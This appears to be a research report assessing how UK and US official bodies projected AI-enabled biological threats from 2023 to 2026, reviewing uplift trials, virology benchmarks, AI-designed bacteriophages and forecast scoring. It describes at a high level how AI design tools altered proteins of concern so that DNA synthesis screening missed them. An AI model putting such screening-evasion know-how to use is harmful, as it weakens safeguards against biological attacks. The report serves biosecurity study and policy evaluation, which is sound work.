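# Government and commission projections of AI-enabled biological threats, 2023 to 2026

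## How official bodies state a projection and how it can be checked

Since 2023, government departments, intelligence agencies, commissions and scientific panels in the United Kingdom and the United States have published views on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will help people cause biological harm, chiefly through the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin. A few named a year, while others wrote that the danger was growing or had not arrived. This report examines what they said about when AI would make biological attacks easier, and whether they were right.

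Readers cannot check these projections just by comparing each document with the news. Many don't say when the projected event is expected. Some use phrases like "realistic possibility", which has a fixed numerical meaning for British intelligence analysts but isn't on the American scale. Biological attacks are also so rare that a few years without one would be consistent with almost any estimate of the risk.

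### The tools, and what stands between knowledge and harm

In this debate, "AI" covers two different technologies. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained mainly on text and answer questions in ordinary language. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or propose biological designs. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that the two technologies carry different risks. Language models might let more people do what only a small number of experts can do already, while design tools might increase the worst harm that the most skilled groups could cause.

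Projections of wider access are easier to check than projections of a higher ceiling, because researchers can recruit novices and test them. A higher ceiling concerns expert teams, who may work in state laboratories closed to outsiders. The two technologies have also begun to merge, as Sandbrink expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes AI agents that operate specialised biological tools for a user, though it found little research on how much this helps people without training.

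Uplift is the measured increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what they could do without it. Researchers measure it by giving two groups the same task, letting one use the model and restricting the other to, for example, the internet, and then comparing the results. A model's high exam score or impressive answer is not a measure of uplift. In an early classroom exercise, students with no scientific training gathered worrying information from chatbots within an hour. Sandbrink pointed out that there was no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so nobody could tell from the exercise what the chatbots had added.

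Even a proper trial measures the real concern only indirectly, because testing people on actual weapons work could break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers often use "benign proxy tasks" instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Someone then has to judge how far success at the harmless task carries over to weapons work.

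Knowledge is only one barrier, since a would-be attacker also needs materials and equipment. Policy documents discuss synthetic DNA more than any other material because it turns a digital design into something physical. They therefore often cover synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who those customers are.

Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) distinguishes three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, such as a small adjustment that makes a protocol work. "Somatic" knowledge is manual skill. "Communal" knowledge arises when specialists from several fields work together. The paper's evidence includes observers' accounts of student teams in an annual genetic engineering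 competition. Although the teams had guidance from senior scientists, one student who had planned to share in the laboratory work gave it up after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics.

Sandbrink thought AI assistants might lower the barriers posed by weak and communal tacit knowledge but leave the somatic barrier, the need for hands-on skill, largely intact, at least until laboratory robots improve. If so, an official body could correctly project what information chatbots will provide and still be wrong about attacks because the remaining barriers prevented them.

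### Four kinds of statement

A timing judgement is a statement in an official document that says when, or by when, a threat or capability will arrive, or that it has not yet arrived. A hypothetical example of a capability is a chatbot that lets untrained people finish a harmless laboratory task they would otherwise fail. An official could write about it in four ways.

A dated forecast, such as "Chatbots will be able to do this by the end of 2027", is the easiest kind of projection to check. One can wait for the date and run the trial, and if people with the chatbot do no better than people without it, the forecast was wrong. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in 2023, makes a dated forecast when it states that until 2025 reliance on physical supply chains "will almost certainly remain an impediment" to sophisticated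 physical attacks. Dated forecasts are harder to check when the event is vague, as here, where two honest people could disagree about whether an impediment remained.

"Chatbots are making this easier" describes a trend without a date. To refute it, a critic has to show that the same measurement stayed flat or fell between two points in time. If the official never named a measurement, the critic has to pick one, and the official can reply that it was the wrong one. The lack of a visible effect is only weak evidence against the claim, since the effect may come later. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article about synthetic biology and arms control, quotes two claims of this kind from papers for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. According to one paper, kits and online communities were making it easier for less skilled people to do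 work that once took serious training. A later paper listed a growing need for tacit knowledge in the life sciences as a new trend, and both claims could be true of different parts of biology.

"Chatbots cannot do this yet" is a claim about the present, so it can only be checked against what chatbots could do on the day it was written. Suppose the claim is true when officials publish it in March, and in September a company releases a chatbot that can do the task. The statement was still correct when published, but a reader who relies on it in December will be mistaken.

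Checking a claim about the present means finding out both whether it was correct on its date and how long it stayed correct. Its date is the day the official body stopped gathering evidence, which may be months before publication. Testers can sometimes settle the matter later by going back to the models of the time, if they are still available. A weaker claim, such as "we have seen no evidence that chatbots can do this", is harder to disprove because it describes only the evidence officials had seen and leaves open whether anyone had looked for any.

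A conditional projection such as "If chatbots learn to do this, attacks will follow" can be proved wrong only if the condition is met and the consequence does not follow. If the condition is never met, the claim remains untested. If "might" replaces "will", no outcome can count against the claim. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) warns analysts against this wording, giving "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example that hints at a judgement without making clear what it is.

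Readers and later authors can also restate a conditional projection as fact without new evidence. Jefferson and colleagues found this in the debate over synthetic biology a decade before the AI documents, when people in policy circles tended to present speculative scenarios as facts about the present or the near future.

### What the probability words mean

UK intelligence analysts express likelihood using a probability yardstick, a scale that ties set phrases to ranges of probability. Its designers preferred words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. US analysts use a different scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

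| UK phrase | UK range | US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
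| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges and the American one has none, but the two differ more in the middle. An analyst who puts the chance of an event at 42% would write "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. Most readers would take the first as a warning and the second as reassurance, although both express the same estimate. "Realistic possibility" also covers only probabilities below 50%, so an analyst who uses it is saying that the event is less likely than not.

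The likelihood of an event is separate from analysts' confidence in their judgement about it. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low according to how sound the basis for the judgement is, and they take into account how fast the subject is changing. The pace of change in AI would presumably lower that rating. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

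Neither scale covers everything. The American directive binds the intelligence agencies, but advisory commissions can use "could", "may" and "possible" as they please. Readers do not agree on what such words mean. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an article on the CIA's website, describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They broadly agreed about "likely" and "probable", but reached no satisfactory agreement about "possible" or a wide variety of verb forms.

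### Scoring a forecast

Once a phrase stands for a number, one can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for a forecast that contains no information.

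Take the midpoints of two British ranges: 0.975 for "almost certain" and 0.45 for "realistic possibility".

| Claim | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" (0.975) | (0.975 − 1)² = 0.0006 | (0.975 − 0)² = 0.9506 |
| "Realistic possibility" (0.45) | (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 | (0.45 − 0)² = 0.2025 |

If an event judged "almost certain" occurs, the score is close to perfect. If it does not, the score is close to the worst possible, and readers have good reason to doubt how the authors reached their view. With "realistic possibility", the two scores differ by only 0.10 and both lie within about 0.05 of the coin-tosser's 0.25, so readers learn little from either outcome about whether the authors understand the subject.

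Analysts can still reasonably use the phrase. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually hold, so analysts who believe the probability is 45% should say so. But readers can only check such claims in bulk, by collecting a hundred of them and seeing whether about 45 came true. There are far too few published judgements about AI and biology to do that.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

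In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked forecasts by the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit against what later happened. They used internal reports from March 2005 to December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The reports contained 3,881 judgements. About 60% were unconditional forecasts, and the study excluded the rest, which were conditionals (15%) or explanations of past or current events. The analysts had recorded a numerical probability for 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts, and two experts from outside the unit determined the outcomes. The experts could not give a clear yes or no in about a fifth of cases, usually because the forecast was too loosely worded. After these and a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

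The analysts were right 94% of the time, counting a probability above 0.5 as "yes" and anything else as "no". Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who always forecast the overall rate at which events in the set occurred would have scored 0.240. Few of the analysts' forecasts fell between 0.4 and 0.6, so they did not achieve this accuracy by hedging. Their errors came mostly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than the probabilities they gave, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy.

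Mandel and Barnes tested whether the exclusions had made the result look better than it was. When they restored the ambiguous cases with partial marks, the average score worsened to 0.090. They also tried adding the forecasts that had no number because the analyst had written "could" or "might". Treating each of these as fifty-fifty gave 0.097, still a good score.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI and biology. The Canadian analysts forecast the actions of governments and armed groups in regions they knew well, up to about a year ahead. Projections of AI-enabled biological harm often look several years ahead, at a technology with hardly any record to learn from. The analysts' numerical probabilities also appeared only in internal versions of the reports, and the officials who received the final versions saw only words. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel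 and Irwin, 2021) reports that later work on Canadian forecasts again found them accurate but underconfident, and that accuracy falls substantially when readers supply their own meanings for the probability words. It adds that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. A good record in one Canadian division is therefore a reason to take a clearly worded intelligence judgement seriously, but it is not much help in assessing a commission's statement that something "could" happen.

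### Secret evidence and warnings that work

Outsiders cannot check some projections, however well they are worded, because the evidence is secret. The UK's 2023 forecast drew on both intelligence assessments and published research, and readers cannot tell which judgements rest on which. The Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence community's unclassified yearly report, likewise contains conclusions without the secret reporting behind them. Outcomes can be secret too. If police stopped a plot in which a chatbot had played a part, or a state used design tools in a weapons programme, the public might not hear of it for years. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that relevant data is often classified, particularly where it concerns states. Evaluators outside government also withhold results they consider too sensitive to publish.

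A warning can also be hard to check because it may prompt measures that prevent the harm. Suppose a government announces that chatbots will soon help novices with biological weapons, companies strengthen their safeguards, and no attack follows. No one could tell from the absence of an attack alone whether the warning was right and the safeguards worked, or whether there was never much to prevent.

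AI companies have already added safeguards without definitive evidence that their models had reached the level of danger in question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models, and OpenAI switched on extra safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. The companies' own tests contributed to these decisions, so they can't be attributed to government warnings alone. Once the safeguards were in place, nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

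Researchers can partly check projections about capability, such as "chatbots will be able to help a novice", by testing a model with its safeguards removed to see what it would have let people do. They can check a projection such as "there will be more attacks" only against real attacks, of which there are very few.

A few years without an attack are weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Suppose one expert believes that the yearly chance of a serious biological attack has stayed at 1%, and another believes that AI has tripled it to 3%. The chance of three years without an attack is about 97% if the first expert is right and about 91% if the second is. After three such years, an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should favour the first by only about 52 to 48.

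## What tests and events have shown about AI and biological weapons since 2023

Because biological attacks are rare, most of the evidence about whether AI makes them easier comes from tests. Researchers have given models exam questions about laboratory work, graded plans that people wrote with and without a model's help, and watched beginners try the work themselves. A good result on one kind of test may not carry over to another. A model may be able to explain why an experiment failed, but the person using it may never think to ask, and someone with a sound plan may still kill the cells they are trying to grow. An actual attack also requires materials, a place to work and a way to release the agent, and researchers have left these out of laboratory tests.

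### Trials of written plans, 2023 and 2024

RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams of researchers to plan biological attacks on paper and gave some teams language models that were available in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the results in January 2024. Each of the twelve three-person teams played a hostile group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored how workable each plan was, from 1 to 9.

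Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, against 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so twelve teams were too few to exclude a moderate benefit. No plan scored in the range that the specialists called satisfactory.

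The models' refusals also affected the result. One of the two models declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching, so RAND was partly testing the safeguards of 2023. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Three extra teams took part, and the two whose members knew little about either biology or language models came last and third from last of all 15, although both had a model. The third, whose members were skilled at getting answers out of models, scored highest, but its chat logs and conversations with the team suggested that it succeeded by diligently reading scientific papers. Its plan also did not go through the panel discussion, which had lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average.

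RAND announced that the result showed language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) objected that this might overstate the finding, because the researchers had tested only whether people could produce a plan. The objection seems right. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful, so officials could not use the result to estimate when a better model might become useful.

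OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a larger trial in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone wrote answers to five questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

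Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy but might be improving experts' access to information.

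OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so they may have gained more than the students because of the missing safeguards rather than their expertise. Participants also had only five hours, whereas a real group could take months, and they could not use the model with a web browser or data-analysis tools. The test required only written answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a participant could carry out the work.

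### Examination scores and new safeguards in 2025

By early 2025 models were beating specialists on questions about practical laboratory problems. The best-known evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, developed its 322 questions about how to diagnose and fix problems in virus experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts.

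Scores have since risen further. The newest models score 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

This test is closer to laboratory work than a textbook examination is, because troubleshooting draws on experience that scientists often don't write down. Models appear to have acquired some "weak" tacit knowledge, the kind that could be put into words. But in each question an expert has already described the problem, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. AI developers accept this limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, places the Beam model among the highest scorers on the virology test but adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

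Anthropic meanwhile ran its own plan-writing trials with its Claude models. In results published in March 2025, novices with Claude wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help a person with basic technical training, though it had not established this. In July 2025 OpenAI, also as a precaution, treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model might give a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had argued that it would be wrong to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

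Both decisions, made in 2025, show that the available tests could no longer provide evidence of safety. A company that promises to act unless it can rule out a risk needs such evidence, and for a while models' poor test scores provided it. If a model can't answer questions about failed experiments, it probably can't help a beginner fix one. A passing score removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that beginners succeed with the model's help. The classifications therefore don't prove that the models were dangerous, or confirm any official prediction that AI would let novices make biological weapons by 2025.

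### Designed viruses and DNA screening, autumn 2025

In September 2025, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two biological design tools trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team built and tested the designs in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that 16 produced working viruses, many with sequences substantially different from known ones. Earlier models had designed single proteins or genes rather than the complete genome of something that could reproduce.

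The experiment is less relevant to weapons than it may sound. The researchers started from a small, well-studied virus, and according to later work that Chan and colleagues cite, Evo 2's designs stayed evolutionarily close to known sequences. A dangerous human pathogen would also need to spread between people and cause serious disease, and a new sequence does not by itself give a virus either ability. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in the laboratory that it worked.

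The experiment also did not measure uplift. An expert team carried it out, and no second team attempted the same task without the models, so the results don't show how much time or skill the models saved. They do show that experts could complete the task with the models, which is relevant to Sandbrink's concern that design tools would raise the worst harm skilled groups could do.

A month later, in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues reported a weakness in synthesis screening. Much screening software compares orders with known dangerous sequences, so it might miss a redesigned protein that has a different sequence but does the same job. Working entirely on computers, the researchers used AI design tools to alter proteins of concern, then tested whether several screening programs flagged them. Some programs missed many of the altered versions. Before publishing, the researchers worked with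 the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught most, but not all, of the altered versions.

Because the team never made the proteins, nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The episode still confirmed that AI could weaken one of the physical safeguards that official assessments relied on. It also makes projections on the subject harder to score. A forecast that AI design would get past DNA screening was partly correct before the repair and much less so after it, and the public learned of the problem only once most of it was fixed.

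### The laboratory trial with novices

The most informative experiment so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. It randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had tested only brief tasks.

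Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. They could then attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Those in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

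The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these stood in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to use. The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many participants would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus.

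Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group was about a fifth less likely to succeed (a ratio of 0.79), but that estimate is extremely uncertain because only nine people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

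The trial was too small because its planners had expected many more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant on the researchers' test. Hong and colleagues later calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it had tripled them.

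The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but a trial that makes several such comparisons will sometimes produce a significant result by chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

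Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure was above 1. For completing all three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, the value that would mean AI had no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended and they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than the result they had planned to report.

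The trial therefore neither proves nor rules out a modest benefit. The AI group got further on nearly every step, which is some evidence that chatbots helped novices in mid-2025. There is stronger evidence that chatbots had not yet removed the need for training, since about 95% of people with unfiltered models, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks did not complete the central tasks.

It is hard to judge how this result applies to a real attacker, because the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find a laboratory or obtain materials, and they practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into a single project. But a real attacker could study in the evenings, which the rules forbade, and could work with others for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their estimate as a worst case. The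 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, and the charity Sentinel Bio funded the trial. Each had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers say neither had authority over the design.

Participants started the trial with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last few weeks. Companies had released stronger systems by the time the results appeared, so the results apply to mid-2025 systems and quickly became outdated as a guide to current ones.

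### How well experts foresaw the result

Before the results were known, researchers asked 77 people to predict them. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish the three central tasks.

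| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help much more than it seems to have done, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are for a beginner. The experts also overestimated what novices could do. One trial with so few successes can't show that experts in general exaggerate, but official bodies rely heavily on the judgement of such people.

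Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, counting both accidents and attacks. The median answer fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents saw the trial's results. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%, roughly twice their first estimate, even though the AI group's success rate was five times as high. This suggests respondents thought that most of the obstacles between a trained novice and a disaster were ones the trial had not measured.

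### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text can't convey. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may be a better way to learn skills such as sterile handling or judging cell health by eye.

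Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author at Active Site, said they often quickly produced answers that were plausible but wrong, Hindustan Times reported. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much this mattered. They focused on the DNA-joining task, where participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the manual work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 began their last attempt with choices that could have worked, and that 12 people completed the task.

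Of those 29, about 41% succeeded at the manual part. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than the headline figures suggested and that the models' mistakes were a larger one. The argument is persuasive about this task, but the people who made the right choices may also have been more capable, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. The reanalysis also does more to explain why so few people succeeded than to explain the difference between the groups, since people without AI requested the correct materials about as often.

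The distinction matters for projections because manual skill would improve slowly, if at all, as chatbots get better, whereas newer models tend to give fewer wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and coped better with badly worded questions. They expect a repeat of the trial to show more uplift. Forecasters were less convinced that it would. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030.

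*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because some kinds of misuse would need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half the novices who had only the internet managed to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But joining DNA and producing a virus were much harder than expected, so the trial can also be evidence for the barrier. Both critiques come from people who work at or with SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks. That is no reason to dismiss what they found in the transcripts, but nobody has yet tested their prediction in a laboratory.

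The models' help is much clearer on purely computer-based work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study covering eight sets of such tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval about 2.6 to 6.9). Even on these tasks, people did not get all the help the models could provide. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, above the experts' average but far below what the newest models score on their own.

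Laboratory robots could eventually narrow this gap between computer work and manual work, as Sandbrink expected. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. An operator still needs the robot and a laboratory, a serious obstacle for someone working alone but a smaller one for an organised group.

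### Tests of newer models in 2026

Anthropic's more recent trials involved people with doctorates in biology instead of novices. In 2025 it reported that experts with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as experts with only the internet on a written task about reconstructing a virus. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a trial in which 33 participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 and those without it 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The judges did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

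These trials provide much stronger evidence than those of early 2024 that models improve what people write. That isn't surprising, since the models are far better and Anthropic could remove the refusals that had hampered RAND's teams. But the trials are small, and the company ran them on its own products. Because they recruited experts, they provide some evidence on whether AI helps people who already have most of the skills, a question the novice trial didn't address. Hong and colleagues suspect that such people get more out of a model because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Repeating the laboratory trial with trained biologists would test this.

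Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help produce novel weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. The company treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 and applies the matching safeguards. As in 2025, this is a precaution, and nobody has shown novices making chemical or biological weapons with a model's help. The company judges that these models have not reached CB-2.

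Repeating the novice trial with current models would be the most useful addition to this evidence. However, Active Site finished its last session in August 2025 and did not publish until February 2026, and an official body that waits for such results will usually read about models that companies have already replaced.

### The public record of attacks

No biological attack since 2023 is publicly known to have depended on help from AI. For small attacks, this can be compared with a historical rate. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 attacks by non-state groups that the Global Terrorism Database recorded over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. (Their report prints the share as 0.0001%, but the counts give about 0.017%.) Most of these biological attacks killed nobody, and the average was a quarter of a death per attack.

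Analysts emphasize different obstacles when explaining why past biological attacks failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use botulinum toxin as a weapon, which Mouton and colleagues attribute to its poor understanding of the bacterium. If they are right, a good AI model might now supply the kind of knowledge the cult lacked. Others stress that attackers have to hide from the police while working with limited means, and a chatbot helps less with those problems.

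Attempts are recorded much less completely than attacks. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that OpenAI had suspended the accounts of users who asked about biological weapons but had not reported them to American law enforcement, which no US law required it to do. Some of those users may have been curious or testing the system, and outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

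A handful of attacks would be as hard to interpret as a few years without any. The historical rate of 36 biological attacks in 50 years implies about two worldwide in any three years, most of them without deaths. If AI had doubled that rate, the expected number would be about four. But at the old rate, about one in six three-year periods would still have four or more attacks, so a count of four could easily be chance.

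## The UK government's 2023 forecast of generative AI risks to 2025

On 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published three papers on the risks of advanced AI. One of them, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, is easier to check than most official writing on the subject because its forecast has an end date and many of its claims use the probability yardstick. Generative AI creates new content, such as text or images, and includes chatbots.

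Little of the document is about biology. The word "biological" appears once, in a three-sentence paragraph headed "Weapon instruction". Two sentences about terrorists and two in the conclusions are also relevant. Most of the rest is about hacking, fraud and false information. Officials judged that digital risks were the most likely to materialise and would have the highest impact to 2025.

### The document and its evidence

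The government described its evidence in a single sentence, which said that officials drew on "existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source" (publicly available material). Officials gave no references and did not say which claims came from secret intelligence. They also left out the confidence ratings that British analysts attach to their judgements. Readers therefore cannot tell how much evidence officials had for their view of terrorists' supply problems, about which they were almost certain.

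Officials excluded military uses of AI. Their paragraph on weapons concerns "non-state violent actors", so the forecast apparently does not cover a government using AI in a secret weapons programme. They did not mention biological design tools, although their definition of generative AI is broad enough to include a model that generates protein sequences. The forecast therefore mostly covers wider access to existing methods. Officials barely discussed Sandbrink's other concern, that AI might increase the worst harm experts could cause.

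The forecast, an annex to the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023), reflects what officials thought in 2023, before RAND or OpenAI had published a trial of chatbots and biological planning. The web version is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", but the paper's publication page records only one change on that date, the addition of another annex. The biological claims in the web version match those in the original PDF word for word.

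### Three versions of the deadline

The forecast gives its time frame as "to 2025" in the title and several claims, "by 2025" in other claims, and "over the next 18 months" in one. Officials wrote in the summary that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones "by 2025", but in the body they made the same judgement for "the next 18 months".

"By 2025" normally means before 2025 begins, which was 14 months after publication. "To 2025" could mean the same, or it could include all of 2025, which ended 26 months after publication. Eighteen months from publication is late April 2025, which matches neither. Officials may have counted the 18 months from when they were drafting the document. One of its charts shows how fast the app Threads gained 100 million users, and Threads launched in July 2023, so they were still drafting that summer. Eighteen months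 from July 2023 ends in January 2025, so all three phrases might refer to roughly the start of that year. This is a guess, and many readers would take a forecast "to 2025" to include 2025.

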